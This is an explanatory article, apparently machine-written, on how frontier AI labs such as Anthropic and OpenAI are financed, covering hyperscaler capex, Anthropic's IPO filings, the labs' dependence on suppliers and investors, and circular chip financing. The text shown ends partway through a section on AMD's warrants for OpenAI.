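# Frontier AI investment: who funds it, how stable it is, and what moving money to safety research would do

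## Who pays for frontier AI, and how much?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), and Google DeepMind (a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet). To train such a model, a lab runs very large numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months in warehouse-sized buildings called data centers. It needs more chips afterwards to answer users' requests.

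Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than their customers pay them, and a fairly small group of investors, technology companies and lenders covers the difference. The American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, put their planned investment for 2026 above $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. AI safety research, meaning work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and understandable and to measure their dangers, depends largely on the same money. A change of mind among the funders would therefore affect the labs, the financial system and safety researchers together.

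### The participants

Much of the money originally comes from savers. Households, pension funds and insurers own shares and bonds of the big technology companies, often through index funds, and some also back venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC, which all invest state money, have also bought stakes in frontier labs. Those stakes matter to the labs but are small compared with what the big technology companies spend.

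Hyperscalers are the technology companies that build and run computing centers on the largest scale. The term usually refers to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They use some of the capacity for their own products, and most rent out the rest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip ownership, estimated that these five held 71% of the AI computing power it could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes computing power held by Chinese owners, because Epoch's data cover chips made by China's Huawei.

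Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They and the hyperscalers hire construction firms to build data centers, or lease finished buildings from developers. They fill the buildings with chips designed mainly by Nvidia and made mostly in Asia. Memory is a separate bottleneck. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70% of the world's standard memory chips, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by US Federal Reserve economists. The paying customers at the end of this chain are people with monthly subscriptions, businesses that pay by usage, and software companies that build AI into their own products.

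### One dollar, out and back

Suppose a teachers' pension fund buys $1 of new shares in a lab. The lab spends some of it on salaries and a large part on computing power, which it rents from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. The cloud company puts the rent toward the cost of its data centers. As a rule of thumb, the building makes up a quarter of that cost and the equipment inside it three quarters, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. If the whole dollar went into a new data center, builders would get about 25 cents, and the makers of chips, servers and networking gear about 75.

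The money takes longer to come back to the pension fund. The lab trains a model on the rented chips, and an office worker then pays $20 a month to use it. The lab spends most of that $20 on more computing and staff. The pension fund profits only if the lab eventually has money left over, or if another investor pays more for the fund's shares because they expect that it will.

Most of the money for data centers has so far come from the big technology firms' existing businesses, which Aldasoro and colleagues note are very profitable and have historically paid for much of the firms' investment. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's search business took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion that quarter. In that sense, Google's advertisers have been among the main funders of frontier AI, whether or not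 they use it. So have Alphabet's shareholders, since cash spent on chips cannot be paid out to them.

### Equity, debt, capex and free cash flow

A company that needs more cash than its customers provide can sell equity or take on debt. An investor who buys equity owns part of the company and gets part of its future profits, but has no promise of repayment. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest on fixed dates, however the business is doing. If the company fails, lenders have a claim on what remains before shareholders do.

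A small cloud company might collect $50 million from customers in a year and pay $20 million for wages, electricity and other running costs, leaving $30 million in operating cash flow. It then buys servers for $42 million. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which means spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The company's free cash flow is its operating cash flow minus capex, or -$12 million. It has to cover the $12 million shortfall with savings, new shares or a loan.

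The company can still report a large profit, because accountants spread the cost of the servers over the years it expects to use them. Over six years, the period Alphabet generally uses for its servers, the $42 million becomes an annual charge of $7 million, called depreciation, which leaves a profit of $23 million before interest and tax. Some of the most profitable companies in the world can run short of cash this way. Epoch AI calculated that capex at the five hyperscalers had been growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, and the difference is pushing them toward borrowing.

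A frontier lab has a harder version of the same problem, because it must pay for a model before anyone can buy access to it. For example, a lab might spend $1 billion on training in its first year. In the second year, the model brings in $2 billion and costs $0.5 billion to run, leaving a profit of $0.5 billion after training costs. But the lab also spends $4 billion that year training a successor, because customers will leave if a rival's model is better. It therefore needs $1 billion from investors in the first year and $2.5 billion in the second, even though its first model was profitable. Real models may not earn back their costs, and a lab has to reserve computing power long before it knows whether they will.

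Running a new model can also lose money at first. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its AI system Muse was "very compute-intensive to run", and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta can wait for costs to fall because it has an advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors to wait.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In February 2026, they planned to invest about $650 billion that year, according to *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). By the end of October, their plans had grown to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly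 tally of the four companies' accounts.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| All four | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | over $210bn |

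The four companies' combined spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend at least roughly $205 billion more between October and December to meet their plans. Only Microsoft has recently cut its plan, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year, though the companies have not given figures that add up to that amount.

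These totals are a rough guide to AI spending because they include unrelated spending and miss some spending on AI. Soto and colleagues warn that much of capex has nothing to do with AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in third-quarter capex went to its cloud division. Hyperscalers also increasingly lease data centers built by others, and those leases may not appear in capex at all. Analysts disagree about whether to count finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Fitzgerald includes them, while Epoch AI leaves them out of its comparison with cash flow because little cash changes hands at signing. Small differences between published totals usually come from choices like these.

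### The $3 trillion in commitments

A much larger figure began to circulate in October 2026, after Bloomberg went through the filings of all five hyperscalers and found more than $3 trillion in promised future spending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, and the other $1.9 trillion is for purchases, including equipment, construction and energy. Many of these are purchase commitments, contracts to buy computing power or chips over several years. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. A similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so part of the rise since then comes from adding that company.

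The total is too high as a measure of AI construction because some of Meta's money is for consumer hardware and some of Alphabet's and Amazon's is for licensing content. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), also noted that the companies disclose these items in different ways and that Microsoft's purchase figures dated from the end of June. The total is too low as a measure of everything the five companies owe because, according to the same article, Bloomberg left out existing debt and leases already running.

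Adding the $3 trillion in commitments to annual capex would be a mistake. Capex is what a company invested in a given year, while a commitment is a payment it has promised to make later. Much of the $3 trillion will become capex when the goods arrive. If Alphabet has ordered chips for delivery in November, they are among its commitments at the end of September and in its capex by the end of December. The $3 trillion also covers many years. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and a $30 billion lease of that length costs on average $1 billion a year.

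Announced deals make the double counting worse. Suppose a lab agrees to rent $10 billion of computing power over five years, its cloud supplier orders $6 billion of chips to provide it, and the chip designer orders $2 billion of manufacturing. The three announced deals total $18 billion, but the lab has agreed to pay only $10 billion, and the other two sums come out of that. Some announcements are also only statements of intent, or give a maximum that the parties may never reach.

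Data center projects can also be double-counted. Meta holds a 20% share in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and has agreed to rent the sites when they open in 2028 and 2029. A reader could count them once as $41 billion of construction, again as lease commitments, and a third time if Meta's share of about $8 billion appears in its capex.

### AI investment in the wider economy

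National accounts don't report AI investment separately, so economists estimate it from related categories. Aldasoro and colleagues added up spending on data centers and on factories for chips and computers, and found that it had reached about 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP) by mid-2025. All investment in information technology, including ordinary office computers and software, had reached 5% of GDP, above its peak in the dot-com boom of 2000.

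The share has grown since. The research firm TS Lombard expected AI and data center infrastructure to take about 2% of US GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). It also expected the United States to account for more than 80% of roughly $800 billion in worldwide spending. That would leave less than $160 billion for all other countries, including China, whose build-out is also large.

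Aldasoro and colleagues found that the AI boom, at 1% of GDP, was about as large as the American shale oil boom of the mid-2010s and half as large as the dot-com rise in technology investment. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large as the AI boom, relative to the size of each economy. If TS Lombard's estimate of 2% is right, the AI boom is now about as large as the dot-com boom but still much smaller than the booms in Japan and Australia.

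It is harder to say how much this investment adds to economic growth, and published estimates vary widely. The Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, attributed nearly 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. Goldman Sachs concluded that AI had added almost nothing over the whole year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year*.

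Imports explain most of the disagreement. GDP covers only what a country produces at home, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company builds a $100 million data center and fills it with $60 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The subtraction is large, and AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study reported by Fortune (2026). Estimates that skip this step come out very high. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that broadly defined technology investment equaled half of US growth over the year to mid-2026, before subtracting imports.

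The estimate by Soto and colleagues for the first quarter of 2026 is a better guide because it accounts for imports. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage point to annualized growth of 2.1%, roughly a third of the total. Before subtracting 0.45 point for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution was close to 1.2 points. Even 0.73 may be too high, since the calculation includes software and computers that firms would have bought anyway.

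AI's contribution to US growth also changes from quarter to quarter. The US economy grew 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculated that computer and software investment added about as much to that growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation omits the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work, so AI's true contribution was probably positive but much smaller than one would estimate from investment alone.

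Foreign suppliers receive much of the rest. Asian economies provide around 60% of US imports of the products that AI requires, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, and those sales supported growth across Southeast Asia in 2025. If American companies stopped building, their imports would fall, and chip and server makers in Asia would bear a good part of the loss.

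## How much do AI labs depend on a few investors and suppliers?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest frontier labs without a richer parent company to fund them. Each rents nearly all of its computing power from a few firms. Several of those firms also own part of the lab, sell its models or compete with it.

Anthropic's dependence is easier to measure than OpenAI's. Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish its accounts and main contracts in a registration statement (an S-1). OpenAI is still private, so outsiders piece together its finances from announcements and its partners' disclosures.

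### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) traces the change to two items in the company's S-1, as amended on November 2. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power it books years ahead. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

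Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' account of an earlier draft of the filing, cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the operating loss was $1.26 billion on revenue of about $33 billion. Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's running costs, so it needs investors mainly for the much larger bills it has agreed to pay later.

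Anthropic's accounts also show a net loss of $104.0 billion for the same nine months. Sacra, which researches private companies, attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of Anthropic's financing, chiefly convertible notes. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). If a note entitles Amazon to one share for $5.05 and the share becomes worth $83, Anthropic owes Amazon something worth about $83. Accountants record the increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Most of the net loss therefore results from Anthropic becoming more valuable.

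A fairly small share of customers provides most of the revenue. Two customers, whom Reuters did not name, provided nearly a quarter of it in 2025. By Sacra's count, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, and roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each.

Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of business under contract that it had yet to deliver. By early November, it had committed to pay suppliers about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure over roughly two decades.

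### The listing and the owners

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. In its closing statement, Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering totaled $93.5 billion, at $83 a share. It also sold $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares privately to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its own listing in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

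Zinner (2026), who read the final prospectus, reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Amazon has not converted all of its notes into stock, and Technopolis News reported that doing so would raise its stake to 23.8%. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each hold about $25 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Each stake is less than 2% of Anthropic's total value of about $1.6 trillion.

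Amazon and Google influence Anthropic mainly through contracts. They get their share of any profits but have no say in ordinary shareholder votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of those votes. A separate trust elects most of the board.

### What outsiders know about OpenAI

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Three companies had promised $110 billion of that in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions.

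Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest large backer. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%. The 2026 fundraising has diluted both stakes.

OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, but Microsoft has to record part of OpenAI's losses in its own. Those losses cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Given the size of Microsoft's stake, OpenAI must have lost on the order of $10 billion that quarter. That figure is more than a year old, and a lab's finances can change quickly, as Anthropic's results show.

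Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* in late October that OpenAI had also filed for a listing, which was now expected in 2027. OpenAI had made no public filing by mid-November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock listing | Nasdaq, since November 19, 2026 | Private, listing expected in 2027 |
| Latest large fundraising | About $117bn after fees, November 2026 | $122bn, March 2026 |
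| Valuation | About $1.6tn, November 2026 | $852bn, March 2026 |
| Largest outside owners | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 |
| Latest quarterly revenue | $17.0bn | Not published |
| Signed computing contracts (AIStockWire) | $671.5bn | $730.4bn |

The last row comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks contracts for AI computing power. It counts the contracts at their maximum value and on a different basis from Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion.

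### How concentrated is AI venture funding?

The two labs also received most of the venture funding that went to AI companies in early 2026. Crunchbase, which tracks such deals, counted about $240 billion of AI venture funding worldwide in the first quarter. OpenAI raised $122 billion, about half of the total, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February. Together, the two deals made up more than 60% of the total.

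That quarter was extreme. In all of 2025, Crunchbase put the combined share going to companies developing large general-purpose models at about 40%. The totals also count promised money when a company signs the deal, including the $35 billion that Amazon promised only on certain conditions.

"Venture funding" is a slightly misleading name for deals of this size. Amazon and Nvidia promised almost two thirds of OpenAI's round, and both sell it computing power or chips. Ordinary venture funds could not have replaced them, since investors put less than $90 billion into all other AI companies combined that quarter.

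### If an investor withdraws

Shareholders cannot withdraw the money they invested in a company. If Amazon sells its Anthropic shares, another investor pays Amazon, and Anthropic keeps the cash it received years ago. But Amazon's stake was worth roughly $200 billion in late November, and trying to sell even a quarter of it quickly would lower the price at which Anthropic could issue new shares.

However, a lab can lose money that a partner has promised but not yet paid. Google will provide another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and up to $2.5 billion from AMD depends on the delivery and installation of its chips. Both sums were twice as large before Google and AMD bought shares in November. Zinner points out that these purchases counted toward their earlier promises, so $12.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale was money Anthropic already expected, though it now has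 the cash without having to meet the conditions.

If Google refused to pay its last $10 billion, Anthropic would lose less than a tenth of what it raised in November. OpenAI was more exposed when it announced its round, because Amazon's conditional $35 billion made up more than a quarter of the total.

A lab's dependence on a partner can affect the price of its shares long before anyone withdraws. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. By then, other investors were offering to invest at valuations above $800 billion. Amazon paid roughly the February price, so it got more than twice as many shares as it would have at those valuations. It may have had an earlier right to that price, but a financial investor with no data centers would have struggled to get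 the same terms.

### If a computing supplier withdraws

Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for more than nine tenths of the value of OpenAI's supplier contracts. AIStockWire lists about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It also lists $248 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together owe Amazon, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

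Over the coming years, Anthropic must pay its main cloud suppliers at least $121.3 billion (Google), $110.0 billion (Amazon) and $44.9 billion (Microsoft), whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end each contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

Losing a supplier would hurt a lab most while computing power is scarce, as it was in late 2026, when Microsoft said that demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, judging from Sacra's figures, and half of that went on short-term rentals at higher prices. A lab that suddenly lost a large supplier would have to rent much more computing power at those higher prices, if it could find enough.

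One of Anthropic's suppliers can leave quickly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series on the company's finances by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, rents Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Three months of that rent equals almost two fifths of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill.

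If SpaceX gave notice and Anthropic found no replacement, Anthropic would probably protect its paying customers first. Serving them cost about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly a quarter of its total computing bill, and much of the rest paid for research and training. Anthropic could move chips from training to serving customers and keep most of its revenue for a while. That would delay its next model, and customers might move to a rival with a better one.

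Labs can move work between suppliers, but only slowly, because the suppliers use different chips and engineers have to adapt the software to each. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and argues that this makes its service more resilient. Using several types of chip helps most if one type has a fault or arrives late. It would help less if a lab lost a supplier that provided tens of billions of dollars' worth of capacity, since the other suppliers have few idle chips to offer.

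Suppliers have strong reasons to keep their contracts with AI labs. All of the AI computing contracts that AIStockWire lists for Oracle are with OpenAI, and Oracle could not easily find another customer for $300 billion of capacity. A supplier is less likely to break off a contract than to deliver late, raise prices at renewal or favor its own models when chips are short.

### If a partner stops selling the lab's models

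Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud company they already use. Amazon, Google or Microsoft bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 44%, or about $14.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

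If Amazon stopped offering Claude, customers who use it there could buy it directly from Anthropic or through Google or Microsoft. Some would instead switch to another model on Amazon's cloud, because that would take less effort than approving a new supplier. They may have already approved Amazon's security arrangements and committed to spending a certain amount there each year. Anthropic would lose those customers and have to win back others one at a time.

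If Amazon removed Claude from its cloud platform, it would lose its fees and damage a company in which it holds a large stake. But Amazon and Google also sell their own models, and Anthropic told investors that its three cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A cloud company can gradually steer customers toward its own product through prices or prominence, without removing Claude.

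OpenAI depends less on this route because it sells ChatGPT subscriptions directly to a very large number of people.

### If investors and lenders stop providing money

Finally, labs depend on markets as a whole. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, and it can pay them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The $117 billion it raised brings the total to nearly $250 billion, before subtracting anything it has spent since.

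Anthropic could pay the first year's commitments from its cash, but the cash left over would cover only about a fifth of the remaining $825 billion. Customers or new investors must provide the rest. Anthropic's costs also hardly fall when its sales do. If revenue had been a fifth lower in the third quarter and costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $0.6 billion. It could sustain losses like that for years, but lenders would notice them immediately.

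Lenders already want another company to back Anthropic. A long lease gives them predictable payments, but Epoch AI explains that they have little evidence of how such a young company would cope with a bad year. Broadcom and Google have longer records, so their backing makes the loans easier to obtain. One entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Broadcom stopped giving guarantees, Anthropic would pay more for its next chips or get fewer of them, even if its own business hadn't changed.

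Broadcom also lets Anthropic postpone some of its equipment rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement under which Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this rent with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years if it made no repayments. The rate rises to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, so the credit becomes more expensive when Anthropic is already in trouble.

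A closed market would probably be more dangerous for OpenAI, because its computing contracts are larger in total, by AIStockWire's count, and it has not yet sold shares to the public. Most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730.4 billion it could avoid paying.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent, Alphabet, so it has none of these outside investors to satisfy. Alphabet also designs the chips, runs the data centers and sells the models. Google's search business alone brings in nearly four times as much as Anthropic. Meta's AI researchers likewise depend on the company's advertising business.

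A lab owned by a larger company has a single backer and cannot easily turn to another. If Alphabet's board halved spending on frontier models, Google DeepMind could not sell shares to make up the difference. It also competes with outsiders for its parent's chips. Every TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is one that Google DeepMind cannot use, and Alphabet gains from the rental through both the fees Anthropic pays and its stake in Anthropic.

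xAI is somewhere in between. SpaceX earns money from rockets and satellite internet, but it is far less rich than Alphabet or Meta, and it turned to public investors for $75 billion in June. It also earns rent from a competitor. Anthropic's agreements with it could be worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, according to Dina's account of the draft filing, though Anthropic can get out of most of that. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or cover the cost of the chips itself. xAI therefore relies on capital markets and on a rival lab, even though it has a large parent.

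### What the FTC found in 2025

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

The staff found that, besides shares, some cloud companies had received rights to part of the lab's revenue, to consultation or some control over certain decisions, or to exclusivity, which limited the lab's dealings with other partners. The labs also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. For example, a cloud company might invest $4 billion and the lab might agree to spend $3 billion of it renting the investor's machines.

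The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other AI companies to get, make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about labs that compete with them. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Labs' deals with cloud suppliers have since become less exclusive. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In January 2025 it accepted only a right to match other suppliers' offers for new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave up that right. Anthropic, which relied mainly on Amazon and Google at the time of the FTC's study, has added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers.

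Spending requirements have grown sharply over the same period. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services in the October 2025 agreement that freed it to buy elsewhere. Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, more than eight times as much. These commitments make it harder for the labs to stop paying their existing suppliers, even though they can now add others.

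The contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1 now also let the public read the terms on which Google and Amazon provide money, although the company blacked out the revenue targets, many prices and the amounts of computing power involved.

### Do rival backers or a stock listing solve the problem?

Anthropic can reasonably reply that it has several competing backers. If Google demanded unacceptable terms, Amazon and Microsoft would be glad to take its place. Anthropic is therefore in a stronger position than OpenAI was when Microsoft was its only supplier, which probably explains why no partner has obtained a vote. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

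Having several backers protects a lab much less if they all get into difficulty together. The seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately all sell chips, memory or computing power, so a fall in AI spending would hurt them all. Anthropic's contracts with three cloud companies also each set a minimum payment. If it lost a third of its customers, it would still owe those minimums, which total at least $276 billion.

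A public listing does more to reduce dependence on particular partners. Public investors provided almost four fifths of the money in November's share sales. The suppliers' $26 billion was useful but no longer essential, because Anthropic can now sell more shares without asking Amazon or Google to take part.

In exchange, Anthropic now depends more on the stock market as a whole. Its shares fell almost to the $83 offer price on the second day of trading before closing at $88.91. A lower price doesn't reduce the cash Anthropic has already raised, but if the shares fell by half, it would have to issue twice as many to raise the same amount again. It would also be most likely to need the money then, because customers would be cutting back while it still had to pay suppliers.

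OpenAI has not yet had the chance to make this exchange. If investors lose interest in AI before OpenAI goes public, the company will have to go back to Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank for money, and they may have less to spend by then.

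## What is circular financing, and does it inflate demand?

Amazon and Nvidia, which promised most of the money in OpenAI's latest fundraising, also sell OpenAI computing power and chips. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products or commits to buying them. Critics suspect that suppliers are paying for their own sales.

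Circular financing inflates demand when the supplier could not otherwise sell its goods. AI chips were scarce in 2026, so suppliers' money probably affected which labs got chips more than how many were sold. The financing also left suppliers with more to lose if the labs fail.

### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. That is close to Nvidia's actual margin. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, so products it sold for $10 billion cost about $2.5 billion to make.

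The table follows the chip maker's running totals in billions of dollars, leaving out tax and overheads.

| After the chip maker... | Change in cash | Revenue | Profit or loss | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buys the shares | -10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| makes the chips | -13 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| sells the chips to the lab | -3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| writes off its stake because the lab fails | -3 | 10 | -3 | 0 |

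After the sale, the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, although it has $3 billion less cash than it started with. Those accounts are accurate. The lab received real chips, and its shares may turn out to be worth far more than $10 billion. But the chip maker's whole profit depends on the value of its shares in the lab, which is also its customer.

If the lab fails, the chip maker loses its $10 billion stake. Its earlier $7 billion profit reduces the net loss to $3 billion, which is what it spent making the chips. The chips may still work, but they belong to the lab, and the lab's lenders have first claim on the money from selling them.

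The failed deal costs the chip maker more if other buyers were waiting. It would have made $7 billion by selling the chips to a customer with its own cash, but it lost $3 billion instead, a difference of $10 billion. In a shortage like that, the chip maker would have sold the chips anyway, so its investment didn't create any demand. In a glut, the chips would have gone unsold, so the $10 billion of revenue exists only because the chip maker funded the purchase.

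The stock market can magnify the effect. If investors value the chip maker at 25 times its annual profit and expect the extra $7 billion in profit every year, they will add $175 billion to its market value. They would be wrong to count on that profit if the sales depend on the chip maker investing another $10 billion each year.

### Nvidia and OpenAI

Real deals are more complicated, and some change a great deal after they are announced. In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Gigawatts measure how much electricity the data centers can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to European Business Magazine's *Nvidia Ditches $100bn OpenAI Deal for $30bn Bet*, Nvidia was to invest $10 billion each time OpenAI put a gigawatt into service.

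Even that plan was only partly circular. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had estimated that each gigawatt required about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. Each installment would have covered less than a third of that, and OpenAI would have had to find the rest elsewhere.

The companies had signed only a letter of intent, not a final contract. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in December that the two sides still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, Huang was saying that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026).

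Nvidia then replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, part of the fundraising that closed in March. European Business Magazine reported that OpenAI would spend much of the money on Nvidia hardware. A tally of AI investment that included the original $100 billion would therefore be $70 billion too high.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD, a rival chip designer, offered OpenAI its own shares instead of buying OpenAI's. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages, as it takes delivery of chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600.

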